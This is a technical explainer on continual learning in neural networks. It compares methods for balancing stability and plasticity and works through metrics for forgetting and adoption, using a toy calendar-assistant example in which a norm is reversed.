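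They found that changes did more damage when the buffer was large. Two changes on CIFAR10 cut the accuracy of plain replay from 66.2% to 36.1% with 5,000 stored images, but only from 34.4% to 29.3% with 500. They attribute this to a large buffer keeping outdated images for longer. But replay with the small buffer also had less accuracy to lose, and replay with the large one was still more accurate after the changes.

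These results are only indirect evidence about norms, because the images changed but their labels did not (virtual drift). When a norm is reversed, requests look the same as before, so a detector that compares the network's uncertainty about them would find nothing. Even with photographs taken eight to ten years apart, that detector caught only about half of the changes until Ashrafee and colleagues replaced it with one that compares the network's internal features. A company that rewrites its own rule knows when the change happened, but it still has to choose which examples to delete. AMR deletes everything stored for a class, which Ashrafee and colleagues acknowledge can discard material that is still relevant.

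### Distillation from the earlier model

In distillation, a frozen copy of the earlier model is the teacher. Training penalises the updated model for output probabilities that differ from the teacher's, and a higher penalty weight, λ, gives more stability. The method doesn't need the old labels, but it requires keeping a second model in memory and running it on each example. Some variants store the teacher's outputs in the buffer instead.

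On a reversed case, the teacher gives the old answer. Suppose it is certain of that answer and the new data have the updated label. If p is the updated assistant's probability of giving the old answer and λ is the weight on the distillation penalty, the combined loss is −log(1 − p) − λ log p, which is lowest at p = λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the updated assistant would show the calendar half the time. Deleting stale examples from the buffer doesn't solve this, because the teacher still gives the old answer to similar requests. The trainer would have to apply the distillation penalty only to unchanged cases.

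### Gradient projection

Gradient projection changes the direction of an update so that it does not raise the loss on old examples. Averaged Gradient Episodic Memory (A-GEM) calculates a gradient g_old from stored examples at each step. If g_new · g_old is negative, which means that the two interfere, A-GEM replaces the new gradient with

g = g_new − [(g_new · g_old) / (g_old · g_old)] g_old

This leaves only the part of g_new at right angles to g_old, so a very small step does not change the old loss. The balance depends on how much old behaviour the trainer protects. GEM, an earlier and stricter version, protects each earlier task separately. In a comparison by Lai and colleagues, it took 436 seconds to train, while plain replay took 79.

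Projection stops the toy calendar assistant from fully learning the reversed case if its memory holds colleague-calendar requests with the old label. The old loss has no slope at the start, so projection allows the first training step, which lowers the assistant's score on these requests from 1 to 0. After that, the old and new gradients are opposite, so projection removes the whole update and the score stays at 0, which favours neither showing nor declining. If the memory instead holds only requests for one's own calendar, learning continues and the weights settle at (0.5, −1.5). The assistant then fully declines the reversed requests and still favours showing employees their own calendars, although the first step weakened that answer.

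### Separate or added weights

A system can also freeze the weights it used for earlier tasks and learn new material in separate ones. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Stability-Plasticity Trade-off in Continual Learning from an Architectural Perspective*, explain that this preserves old knowledge because training never overwrites the original weights. The balance depends on how much of the network stays frozen and how much new capacity the system gets. The main drawback is that the network keeps growing. In their experiments, one expanding method used 112 million weights for ten tasks and 224 million for twenty, while iCaRL, a replay method with a fixed network, used 22 million. But after ten tasks on CIFAR100, the expanding method was more accurate, at 61.8% against 54.9% for iCaRL.

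When the correct answer to a case is reversed, freezing preserves the old answer in the old weights. The new weights can learn the updated answer, but the system then needs a way to select which set to use. If it can identify which handbook is in force, it can switch between them. If it combines their outputs, the old weights still bias the result towards showing the calendar. Ashrafee and colleagues excluded freezing methods from their study because frozen weights make it hard for a model to adapt when something it has already learned changes.

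Lai and colleagues compared methods from the other four approaches on CIFAR10. The networks learned ten classes two at a time, saw each image once, and had to choose among all ten classes at test time.

| Method | Approach | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No protection | 18.3% |
| Online EWC | Penalty on weight changes | 17.9% |
| Learning without Forgetting | Distillation | 18.9% |
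| A-GEM | Gradient projection | 18.5% |
| GEM | Gradient projection | 19.8% |
| Experience replay | Replay | 33.1% |
| DER++ | Replay with distillation | 50.3% |

A network that recognised only the last pair would score at most 20%, so penalties, distillation and projection on their own retained almost nothing. EWC's good results on shuffled digits did not carry over to this test. Replay did much better, especially when combined with distillation. No label changed, so these figures measure only retention. After a norm change, strong retention could become a problem, because a method that preserves old answers well will also preserve the stale ones in its buffer.

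### Choosing the balance at the time of use

The methods above normally fix their balance before training. Lai and colleagues found in a preliminary experiment that the best balance varied from one stage to the next. Their own method, ParetoCL, trains a single network to cover a range of balances. At each training step it draws preferences (a₁, a₂) at random, where a₁ is the weight on replayed examples, a₂ is the weight on new ones, and the two add up to 1. A small auxiliary network turns the preferences into the weights of the main network's last layer. Training minimises the average over all preferences of

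a₁ L_replay + a₂ L_new

ParetoCL aims to approximate the trade-off frontier, the combinations of stability and plasticity at which neither can rise without lowering the other. At test time, it tries 20 preferences between the two on each image and returns the most confident answer, the one with the lowest entropy.

With one pass through the training data, ParetoCL had the highest final accuracy on all three image collections tested. Lai and colleagues state that it improved on VR-MCL, its closest competitor, by about 6.6% on CIFAR10, 24.2% on CIFAR100 and 12.3% on Tiny-ImageNet, but their results table supports only the Tiny-ImageNet figure. In the table, ParetoCL's accuracy is 59.95% on CIFAR10 and 24.45% on CIFAR100, compared with 58.43% and 22.31% for VR-MCL, which are relative gains of 2.6% and 9.6%. With five passes, ParetoCL reached 28.8% on CIFAR100, below the best competitor's 30.2%.

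Training ParetoCL on CIFAR10 took 225 seconds, about a fifth of VR-MCL's time but nearly three times that of plain replay. Extra computation alone does not seem to explain ParetoCL's accuracy, since plain replay with three passes through the data took longer, at 289 seconds, and reached only 46.3%.

All of these tests used images with fixed labels, and selecting by confidence could go wrong when a norm changes. Suppose a calendar request is labelled "show" in the buffer and "decline" in the new data, and counts equally in both losses. By the derivation above, the ideal network shows the calendar with probability a₁. Its answers are most confident when the preferences are most lopsided. An a₁ of 0.95 gives a confident "show" and an a₁ of 0.05 an equally confident "decline", so ParetoCL might return either one. The company could fix a low a₁ itself, but that would also weaken protection for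 the 80 unchanged cases.

### Dividing stability and plasticity between two networks

The shape of a network also affects the balance. Lu and colleagues compared image networks that all had about 11 million weights, training each on ten tasks of ten classes each. A standard 18-layer network averaged 86.4% accuracy on new tasks, but by the end its accuracy on earlier tasks had fallen an average of 35.8 percentage points from its best. A network with 10 wider layers averaged 83.4% on new tasks but lost only 33.2 points on earlier ones. They conclude that width favours stability and depth favours plasticity. The evidence for depth is weak, because a narrower network with 26 layers differed from the standard one by less than 0.3 points on both measures, well within the variation between runs.

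Dual-Arch uses two networks, one deep and narrow, the other wide and shallow. For each task, the deep network first learns the new material without regard to forgetting. The trainer then freezes it and uses it as a teacher for the wide network, which learns equally from the correct labels and the teacher's outputs while an existing method protects its earlier knowledge. Only the wide network is needed after training.

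Lu and colleagues added Dual-Arch to five existing methods on four image benchmarks. Final accuracy rose by 0.4 to 10.3 percentage points in all 20 combinations, and the total number of weights fell by about a third to a half. They also report an 87% reduction, but in a separate test with smaller networks. Training took 1.4 to 1.8 times as long because the two networks have to learn one after the other.

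Much of the benefit seems to come from having a second network at all. Removing the deep network lowered average accuracy by 2.6 points, but replacing it with a second copy of the wide one lowered it by only 0.7.

The tasks shared no classes, so no old answer became wrong. If a norm were reversed, the deep network might learn the updated answer quickly and pass it to the wide one. But when Dual-Arch is combined with a replay method, both networks train on the buffer, so outdated labels would reach both.

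Another way to help a network learn is to adjust its weights before each new round of training. In *FIRE*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) replace each weight matrix W with W(WᵀW)^(−1/2), the closest matrix whose columns are at right angles and have length 1. This evens out the weights' strength across directions while changing them as little as possible. A fast approximation adds less than 1% to training time, and they report better results than ordinary training or standard resets on image, language and control tasks. FIRE is meant for systems that can keep training on their past data, so the labels in those data still determine which norm the network learns. A company that used it would first have to correct its old calendar examples.

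## How are stability and plasticity measured separately?

Most measures of continual learning come from an accuracy matrix, a table of the score on each task after each stage of training. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) proposed testing the system on every task, including those it has not yet learned, each time it finishes learning a task. They noted that most earlier work reported only the average score across tasks. A low average does not show whether the system forgot the old tasks or never properly learned the new ones.

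In the invented matrix below, a workplace assistant learns to handle calendar requests, then expense claims, then document sharing, while the norms stay the same. Every answer is yes or no, so an untrained assistant scores 50% by guessing.

| Tested after | Calendars | Expenses | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Stage 1 (calendars) | 80% | 55% | 50% |
| Stage 2 (expenses) | 85% | 90% | 60% |
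| Stage 3 (documents) | 70% | 75% | 95% |

Here a(k, j) is the accuracy on task j after stage k, and T is the number of tasks, which is 3 in this example. Two of the measures each need another score for comparison. One uses b(j), the untrained model's score on task j. The other uses a*(j), the score on task j of a reference model trained on all the tasks up to j at once. In this example, the hypothetical values of a*(1), a*(2) and a*(3) are 80%, 94% and 97%.

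| Measure | Formula | Value here | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | (1/T) Σⱼ a(T, j) | (70 + 75 + 95)/3 = 80 | High scores at the end |
| Learning accuracy | (1/T) Σⱼ a(j, j) | (80 + 90 + 95)/3 = 88.3 | Learning each task well when it arrives |
| Backward transfer | (1/(T−1)) Σ_{j<T} [a(T, j) − a(j, j)] | (−10 − 15)/2 = −12.5 | Keeping or improving the score each task had just after training |
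| Forgetting measure (lower is better) | (1/(T−1)) Σ_{j<T} [max_{k<T} a(k, j) − a(T, j)] | (15 + 15)/2 = 15 | Ending close to the best earlier score |
| Intransigence (lower is better) | (1/T) Σⱼ [a*(j) − a(j, j)] | (0 + 4 + 2)/3 = 2 | Learning new tasks as well as the reference model |
| Forward transfer | (1/(T−1)) Σ_{j≥2} [a(j−1, j) − b(j)] | (5 + 10)/2 = 7.5 | Beating an untrained system on tasks not yet taught |

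Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues introduced the forgetting measure and intransigence in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018). They objected that backward transfer ignores what happens between learning a task and the end of training. In the matrix, the calendar score rises from 80% to 85% before dropping to 70%. Backward transfer shows a loss of 10 points, while the forgetting measure shows a loss of 15 because it is calculated from the peak. Chaudhry and colleagues defined intransigence for one task at a time. The table averages it over tasks, following later work such as *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026).

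"Forward transfer" has two meanings. In the table, it is measured by testing the system on a task before it has trained on that task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning*, instead compare a(j, j) with the score of a new model trained on task j alone. If such models scored 91% on expenses and 96% on documents, the assistant's forward transfer in this sense would be (−1 − 1)/2 = −1, even though it is positive under the table's definition.

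Average accuracy, learning accuracy and backward transfer are linked by an identity:

average accuracy = learning accuracy + ((T − 1)/T) × backward transfer

In the example, 88.3 − (2/3) × 12.5 = 80. When two models have similar average accuracy, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato prefer the one with larger backward and forward transfer. The identity shows a problem with this advice. If the averages are equal, the model with higher backward transfer must have had lower learning accuracy, so choosing by backward transfer means choosing the model that did worse on tasks when it first learned them.

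*Don't forget, there is more than forgetting* (Díaz-Rodríguez, Filliat and colleagues, 2018) averages results over every stage rather than only the last, because a system may be in use throughout. On the matrix above, this gives an accuracy of 82.5 and a backward transfer of −6.7. The paper splits backward transfer into "remembering", which is 1 minus any net loss (0.93 here), and positive backward transfer, which is any net gain (0 here). Because the averaging comes first, the 5-point gain on calendars after stage 2 reduces the net loss but doesn't count as positive backward transfer.

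They also calculate forward transfer without subtracting the untrained model's score. All five methods in their experiment then scored exactly 0.10, which is what guessing among a task's ten classes would give, so the result seems to reflect chance rather than transfer. They also combine their measures into one score, which the next section examines.

### Learners that have little to forget

A learner can have a low forgetting score because it never learned much. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) compared several methods on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with each alphabet as a task. GEM had the highest backward transfer, at +14.2 points, but its learning accuracy was only 3.9% and its final accuracy 18.0%. MER, the method the paper introduces, had a backward transfer of +6.1 points, but its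 learning accuracy was 69.1% and its final accuracy 75.2%.

Backward transfer alone can also make the better method look worse. On 20 tasks of rotated digits in the same paper, elastic weight consolidation had a backward transfer of −20.4, against −5.4 for ordinary training. It still finished with higher accuracy, 58.0% against 53.4%, because it had learned each task to 78.4% rather than 58.8%.

Wang, Michel and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Plasticity in Online Continual Learning via Collaborative Learning*, propose relative forgetting, the proportion of its best score that a learner loses:

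relative forgetting on task j = 1 − a(T, j) / max_k a(k, j)

The paper averages relative forgetting over all T tasks. In its example, one learner starts at 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% on five tasks and ends at 10% on all of them. A second learner's scores are half as high throughout. The forgetting measure is 12.5 for the first learner and 6.25 for the second, which makes the weaker learner look twice as stable. Relative forgetting is 42% for both.

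They also derive an approximate lower bound: average accuracy is at least learning accuracy × (1 − relative forgetting). The inequality holds for each task separately but not always for the averages. In their example, the first learner has a learning accuracy of 20% and a relative forgetting of 0.42, so the bound is 20% × (1 − 0.42) = 11.6%, but its actual average accuracy is 10%. The bound fails here because the learner lost the largest share of its accuracy on the tasks it had learned best.

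Published figures for relative forgetting may not be comparable. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) divides by the score just after training instead of the best score, and leaves the latest task out of the average. This gives 14.6% for the three-task assistant, compared with 11.4% using the formula above.

Neither kind of forgetting score corrects for guessing. In *New metrics for analyzing continual learners*, Michel, Chierchia and colleagues (2023) consider a classifier that guesses at random while each of five tasks adds two classes. Its accuracy is 50% with two classes and 10% with ten. It gets a forgetting score of 16 points, although it has learned nothing. Relative forgetting has the same problem, since the formula above gives the guesser 40%, almost the same as the two learners in the earlier example.

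Michel and colleagues correct for the growing number of classes by comparing each score with the score from guessing at the same stage. On a sequence of 100 tasks, ordinary accuracy fell throughout for every method. Their rescaled accuracy showed that the GDumb method stopped accumulating knowledge at around task 25, and plain replay at around task 65. The correction helps in interpreting progress during training, but it doesn't change the final scores or ranking. It also matters less for a norm that keeps the same two possible answers, such as showing a calendar or declining to show it.

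A simpler precaution is to check that the system learned something. *The Art of Not Forgetting A Local Learning Architecture for Continual Learning* (2026) verifies that its language model beats a table of word-pair or character-pair frequencies on all 15 domains before reporting forgetting. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) reports each method's score just after training alongside its final score, because a difference in backward transfer may partly reflect how well each method learned. Scores from before any training are also worth reporting. In that paper, the model already scored 75% on two of the three tasks at the start, and neither backward transfer nor the forgetting measure takes this into account.

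### Comparing models from before and after a change

Recommender systems, which suggest books or films, have no clear sequence of tasks to put in a matrix. Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2026), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, use four scores instead. They split the data at the time of a change. Model 1 trains only on the earlier period, and Model 2 trains on both periods. They then test both models on held-out data from each period. If S(m, d) is the score of model m on test data from period d, with every score between 0 and 1, then

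stability = 1 − [S(1, 1) − S(2, 1)]

plasticity = S(2, 2) − S(1, 2)

Stability is measured by comparing the two models on old data, and plasticity by comparing them on new data. Lavoura and colleagues tried this on five-star book reviews from Goodreads, with 2013 as the earlier period and 2014 as the later one. To create a change, they gave a random half of the books in the later period new identity numbers, so the algorithms treated them as new books. Each score was the share of users whose top 20 recommendations included a held-out book.

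| Algorithm | Stability | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (uses the choices of similar users) | 1.038 | 0.180 |
| Matrix factorisation (BPRMF) | 0.989 | 0.283 |
| Neural network (NeuMF) | 1.008 | 0.276 |

The three algorithms ranked in opposite order on stability and plasticity. This suggests a trade-off, but the evidence is thin, with only three algorithms, one dataset and no error ranges. Stability above 1 means that the later model did better on the old test data than the earlier one, possibly because it had more data about the same readers. Lavoura and colleagues also acknowledge that the later model has seen what users read afterwards, which may bias the stability score, though they doubt that this affects the comparison between algorithms.

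Renaming the books did not make any earlier recommendation wrong, so the experiment resembles adding a norm. The four scores can still be computed when a norm is reversed, but a good update should then lower S(2, 1).

### Falls that end-of-task tests miss

All the measures so far depend on when the tests take place. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had suggested adding rows to the matrix by testing more often, even after every training example. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, tested after every training step and found that when a network starts on a new task, its performance on old tasks drops sharply and then partly recovers. They named this the stability gap, and tests at the end of each task miss most of the drop.

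Their main experiment used replay on 100 kinds of image, split into 20 tasks. At the end of training, average accuracy was 32.9%. They then calculated two worst-case measures. Minimum accuracy takes the lowest score that each old task ever reached after the network had learned it, and averages these lows. Worst-case accuracy adds the current task, where k is the number of tasks so far:

worst-case accuracy = (1/k) × current-task accuracy + (1 − 1/k) × minimum accuracy

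Minimum accuracy was 0.5% and worst-case accuracy was 4.1%, so at some point after the network learned each old task, its accuracy on that task fell almost to zero. Testing only every 1,000 steps raised the measured values to 3.6% and 7.1%, because the tests missed some of the lowest points.

They also propose windowed forgetting, the largest fall within any run of w consecutive tests, averaged over tasks. It needs no task boundaries, so it would suit norms that drift gradually. In the same experiment, the largest fall within ten consecutive tests averaged 56.6 points.

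De Lange and colleagues found the gap with replay, GEM, distillation and penalties on weight changes. Their explanation is that a network has usually fitted the old tasks by the time a new one begins, so the loss on replayed examples has almost no slope. The first few steps therefore mostly follow the new task's gradient. Once these steps have damaged the old behaviour, the replay loss has a slope again and the network relearns what it lost. A weight penalty has the same problem because its gradient is exactly zero until the weights move. Gradient projection likewise did nothing to stop the toy calendar assistant's first harmful step. De Lange and colleagues consider the explanation less complete for GEM, which had a larger gap than replay even though its protective gradients were often substantial at the start of a task.

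The gap appears in other settings too. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) cites studies that found it in language models during continued pretraining. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) reports it even when the network keeps training on all the earlier data, so a lack of earlier data cannot be the only cause. The gap was clearest with optimisers that carry momentum from previous steps, and resetting this momentum at the start of a task often made the gap smaller.

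It is unclear whether the gap is smaller or larger when tasks are similar. De Lange and colleagues trained a network on digits at three successive angles. When they increased the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees, final accuracy fell by 6.6 points, while minimum accuracy fell from 94.3% to 69.2%. Less similar tasks therefore caused a larger gap. But in the joint-training experiment, a network that had first learned two kinds of vehicle forgot little while learning animals and more while learning new vehicles.

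One possible reason is that a rotated digit keeps its label, so similarity helps, while a new kind of vehicle needs a different label from an old one that looks similar. A reversed norm is more like the vehicle example because similar cases now need different answers, so the largest temporary falls in performance may also occur among the unchanged cases most like the reversed ones.

*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reduces the gap by gradually raising the weight of new examples from zero. After a norm change, this method would probably also make the assistant follow the old norm for longer. The gap does little harm if a company trains the assistant offline and releases only the finished version, but it matters more if the assistant learns while people are using it.

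### Changes that accuracy misses

Accuracy measures only whether an answer is right, not how close the system came. *The Gentle Collapse* (Anwar, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four possible answers, the first of which is right. Model A assigns them probabilities of 0.48, 0.49, 0.02 and 0.01, while Model B assigns 0.05, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.15. Both models choose a wrong answer, so they get the same accuracy score, even though A has nearly kept the right answer and B has almost lost it.

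They define six measures that use these probabilities. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. In the table, p is the probability of the right answer, m is the highest probability given to any answer, r is the rank of the right answer, and C is the number of possible answers. The last two columns show the results of the formulas for the two models.

| Measure | Formula for one test case | Model A | Model B |
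|---|---|---|---|
| True-label confidence | p | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Confusion margin | 1 + p − m | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| True-label rank | 1 − (r − 1)/(C − 1) | 0.67 | 0 |
| Log rank | 1 − ln r / ln C | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reciprocal rank | (C − r)/((C − 1)r) | 0.33 | 0 |
| Normalised KL | 1 − min(−ln p, ln C)/ln C | 0.47 | 0 |

Anwar and colleagues trained a network with replay on 100 image classes split into five tasks. When a new task began, accuracy on the first task dropped to near zero within a few passes through the data, while the confusion margin and true-label rank declined over many passes. Among classes with 0% accuracy, the middle half of the confusion margins ranged from 0.32 to 0.50, and one reached 0.85. True-label confidence was much less informative for these classes, with the middle half of its values between 0.00 and 0.01.

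The measures also helped choose what to replay. Replaying more from classes whose log rank was changing raised final accuracy from 36.3% to 41.7%. But using the ordinary loss in the same way gave 41.4% and slightly less forgetting. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit seems to come from having any continuous signal.

Some of these measures are more useful for norms than others. If the only answers are "show" and "decline", the right one ranks either first or second, and all three rank measures reduce to accuracy. The confusion margin is exactly 1 for every correct answer, whether the model is 51% or 99% sure, so it cannot give early warning. (Anwar and colleagues describe a margin of 1 as a perfectly confident correct answer, but their formula does not require confidence.) True-label confidence and normalised KL are more useful because both fall while the answer is still correct.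 They would have detected that the assistant from the previous section, which always declined when tested, still gave "show" a probability of one in six.

A network may still hold the knowledge even when the probability is low. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a network's internal activity. After a linear correction for changes in that activity, the probes recovered a substantial part of the information the network seemed to have lost. Brief retraining, as in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, is another way to check for retained knowledge. Either check could show how much of the old norm a network retains after it learns the new answers in the reversed cases.

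### Scoring the calendar example

The calendar example has 20 reversed cases and 80 unchanged ones. A tester could score the three learners on all 100 requests, once with the old labels and once with the updated ones.

| Learner | Old labels, all 100 | Updated labels, all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 100% | 80% |
| Exact | 80% | 100% |
| Over-applying | 70% | 90% |

All three learners scored 100% on the old labels before the norm changed. If the tester treats the old norm as the first task, the forgetting measure is 0 points for the frozen learner, 20 for the exact one and 30 for the over-applying one. The exact learner's 20 points are all intended, since they come from the requests whose answers the company wanted to change. Of the over-applying learner's 30 points, 20 are intended and 10 are real damage.

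Average accuracy doesn't help either, because a perfect update and no update get the same score. With the old norm as the first task and the new norm as the second, the frozen learner averages (100 + 80)/2 = 90 and the exact learner averages (80 + 100)/2 = 90. No learner could average more than 90, because each reversed case has a different correct answer in the two tests.

The four-score design separates the exact learner from the over-applying one, but it still penalises the exact learner. Stability is 1.00 for the frozen learner, 0.80 for the exact one and 0.70 for the over-applying one. Their plasticity scores are 0, 0.20 and 0.10. The over-applying learner adopted the new norm in every reversed case, but its plasticity is half the exact learner's because its ten wrong refusals also lower the score.

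Stability and plasticity can be measured separately by dividing the requests into unchanged and reversed cases before scoring them. Retention is the share of the 80 unchanged cases that the learner still answers correctly, and adoption is the share of the 20 reversed cases on which it gives the new answer.

| Learner | Retention, 80 unchanged cases | Adoption, 20 reversed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 100% | 0% |
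| Exact | 100% | 100% |
| Over-applying | 87.5% | 100% |

Now only the exact learner gets full marks on both retention and adoption, and the others each lose marks where they went wrong. Accuracy on the updated labels is a weighted average of the two, 0.8 × retention + 0.2 × adoption, and the weights depend on the mix of requests in the test. On this test, the over-applying learner beats the frozen one, 90% to 80%. If the test had contained 5 reversed cases and 95 unchanged ones, with the same ten wrong refusals, the frozen learner would have led by 95% to 90%.

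A real assistant would make some mistakes before the update, which makes retention harder to measure. Suppose it answered 76 of the 80 unchanged cases correctly before the update and 74 after. The net loss is 2, but it might have lost 6 correct answers and gained 4. *ForgetBench* (2026), a test of how long language models retain edited facts, handles this by counting how many of the items answered correctly in one round are still correct in the next. By that measure, retention is 70 out of 76, or 92.1%, and the 4 new correct answers count as learning.

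The unchanged cases also differ in how much they resemble the reversed ones. If 20 of the 80 concern calendars and all ten wrong refusals are among them, retention is 50% on the calendar cases and 100% on the rest. The overall figure of 87.5% does not show this difference, and it would rise if the test included more room-booking requests, even if the assistant had not improved.

Twenty reversed cases are also a small sample. Even if the assistant gets all 20 right, its true failure rate on such requests could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

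## Can stability and plasticity be combined in one score?

Retention and adoption describe an update with two numbers, but ranking ten methods, or letting a program choose the setting λ, requires a single number. The name Stability-Plasticity Area (SPA) suggests a score of this kind, but a literature search found no primary definition. Researchers have defined several other combined scores, and the choice between them can change which method ranks first.

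Suppose two learners are each scored from 0 to 1 on stability (S) and plasticity (P). A cautious learner scores 0.9 for stability and 0.4 for plasticity, while a balanced learner scores 0.6 for both.

| Way of combining | Formula | Cautious learner | Balanced learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (S + P)/2 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Product | S × P | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Harmonic mean | 2SP/(S + P) | 0.55 | 0.60 |

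With the arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.1 in stability makes up for a loss of 0.1 in plasticity, however low plasticity already is. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower of the two scores and is zero if either score is zero. The product stays the same when one score is multiplied by some factor and the other is divided by it. The cautious learner has 1.5 times the balanced learner's stability and two thirds of its plasticity, so their products are equal.

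The product of stability and plasticity is an obvious candidate for a combined score. On a graph with one on each axis, it is the area of the rectangle between the origin and the learner's point. The product is used here only to illustrate the problem and is not the definition of SPA.

The choice of mean can also change the ranking of published results. Lavoura and colleagues reported a stability of 0.989 and a plasticity of 0.283 for matrix factorisation, and 1.008 and 0.276 for the neural network. The neural network leads on the arithmetic mean, 0.642 to 0.636, but matrix factorisation leads on the harmonic mean, 0.440 to 0.433. Both gaps are so small that a careful reader would call the result a tie, but one model would still rank first on a leaderboard.

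### Combined scores that researchers use

*Continual Learning Beyond Experience Rehearsal and Full Model Surrogates* (2025) uses the harmonic mean of stability and plasticity, both calculated from the accuracy matrix. On CIFAR100 split into five tasks, it found that competing methods had high plasticity but only moderate stability, which lowered their combined score.

*SWE-Bench-CL* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, applies the same formula to different components. CL-Plasticity (CL-P) is the learning accuracy of the previous section, and CL-Stability (CL-S) is 1 minus average forgetting. Their harmonic mean is the CL-F1 score:

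CL-F1 = 2 × CL-P × CL-S / (CL-P + CL-S)

For the three-task assistant in the previous section, CL-F1 is 2 × 0.883 × 0.85 / (0.883 + 0.85) = 0.87.

The name comes from the F-score, which combines two kinds of accuracy in search and classification. Like the F-score, CL-F1 has a version with an adjustable weight β. In the usual form of the F-score this would be

(1 + β²) × CL-P × CL-S / (β² × CL-P + CL-S)

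Values of β below 1 emphasise plasticity and values above 1 emphasise stability. Of the two invented learners, the balanced one scores 0.60 at every β, while the cautious one scores 0.55 at β = 1 and 0.65 at β = 1.5. They tie at a β of about 1.22. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one of these values of β over another.

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues combine several criteria into one score with a weighted sum, Σ wᵢcᵢ, where each criterion cᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Their criteria include memory use and computation as well as accuracy and transfer. The three-task assistant scored 0.825 for accuracy, 0.93 for remembering and 0 for positive backward transfer. Weighting these three equally would give it a combined score of 0.59, while dropping positive backward transfer and weighting the other two equally would give it 0.88.

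The Stability–Plasticity Ratio has a misleading name. *Pathway-based Progressive Inference (PaPI) for Energy-Efficient Continual Learning* (2025) defines it for an earlier task i as

1 − [ℓᵢ(now) − ℓᵢ(then)] / [ℓᵢ(random) − ℓᵢ(then)]

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on task i, "then" is the moment just after the network learned that task, and "random" is a network with random weights. The overall score is the average of the task scores over all earlier tasks. In an invented example, a random network has a loss of 0.70, the trained network reaches 0.10 when it learns the task, and its loss later rises to 0.25. The score for this task is 1 − 0.15/0.60 = 0.75, so the network has kept three quarters of its improvement over a random network.

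The formula contains no loss from any new task, so it measures only stability. The paper nevertheless interprets values near 0 as both significant forgetting and greater plasticity. A network reset to random weights would score 0 without having learned anything, and a frozen baseline always scores 1.

The same paper defines a separate plasticity ratio for a new task t:

[ℓₜ(random) − ℓₜ(after)] / [ℓₜ(random) − ℓₜ(before)]

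This measure divides the network's advantage over a random network after training on the task by its advantage before training, where the advantage is the difference between their losses. If the random network's loss is 0.70 and training lowers the network's loss from 0.60 to 0.10, its advantage grows from 0.10 to 0.60 and the ratio is 6. If its loss had started at 0.65 and ended at the same 0.10, the ratio would be 12. The ratio therefore depends heavily on how well the network performed before training, and it has no upper limit, so averaging it with a score that normally lies between 0 and 1 would make little sense.

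### Three meanings of "area"

An area score can measure performance over time, the performance a learner loses while it recovers from a change, or the range of trade-offs a method can reach. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

*AltNet* (2025) uses the area under performance over time for systems that learn by reinforcement, meaning from rewards. If the agent earns return Rᵢ at training step tᵢ, the area is

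Σᵢ ½(Rᵢ + Rᵢ₊₁)(tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ)

Each term is the area of a trapezoid between two neighbouring measurements. Dividing the sum by the length of training, 1 million steps in that paper, gives the average return over the whole run. *AltNet* describes the result as combining stability with final performance. "Stability" here means the agent's reward stays high during training. The formula does not measure whether the agent can still perform earlier tasks.

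The ranking can depend on when the test stops. Suppose a tester measures adoption every 100 training steps, starting when the calendar norm changes. A fast learner scores 0%, then 80% in every later test. A slow learner scores 0%, 40%, 80% and 100%, and stays there. Over 400 steps, the fast learner has the larger average area under the curve, 70% to 67.5%. Over 500 steps, the slow learner leads, 74% to 72%.

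*MEAL* (2025), a benchmark in which several agents learn together, uses this kind of area to detect loss of plasticity. It presents the same task several times and compares the area for each repetition j with the area for the first presentation, numbered 0:

loss of capacity = 1 − AUCⱼ / AUC₀

If the first area is 0.80 and a later one is 0.60, the agent has lost 25% of its capacity to learn the task. *MEAL* smooths the rewards and takes a running average before computing the area. A reward earned early in a repetition counts in every later value of that average, so the measure is particularly sensitive to slow starts. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) uses a simpler equivalent, the mean accuracy over all of a task's batches as the network trains on them. If the tasks are equally hard and this mean declines from one task to the next, the network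 is losing plasticity.

A drop-area ratio instead measures the performance lost during a temporary fall. One definition divides the area between the learner's score and its level before the change by the total area under that earlier level. Suppose the calendar assistant learns while in use, and its accuracy on the unchanged cases falls steadily from 100% to 60% over 100 steps, then rises steadily back to 100% over the next 200. The lost area is a triangle of ½ × 300 × 40 = 6,000 percentage-point steps, out of a possible 30,000, so the ratio is 0.20. Measuring over 600 steps would halve the ratio, even though the fall would be the same.

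If the assistant answers one of these requests per step, a lost area of 6,000 percentage-point steps amounts to about 60 wrong answers. A complete collapse lasting 60 steps would cause the same number, so the area does not distinguish a shallow fall from a deep one. The minimum accuracy that De Lange and colleagues use does distinguish them, since it would be 60% for the shallow fall and 0% for the collapse.

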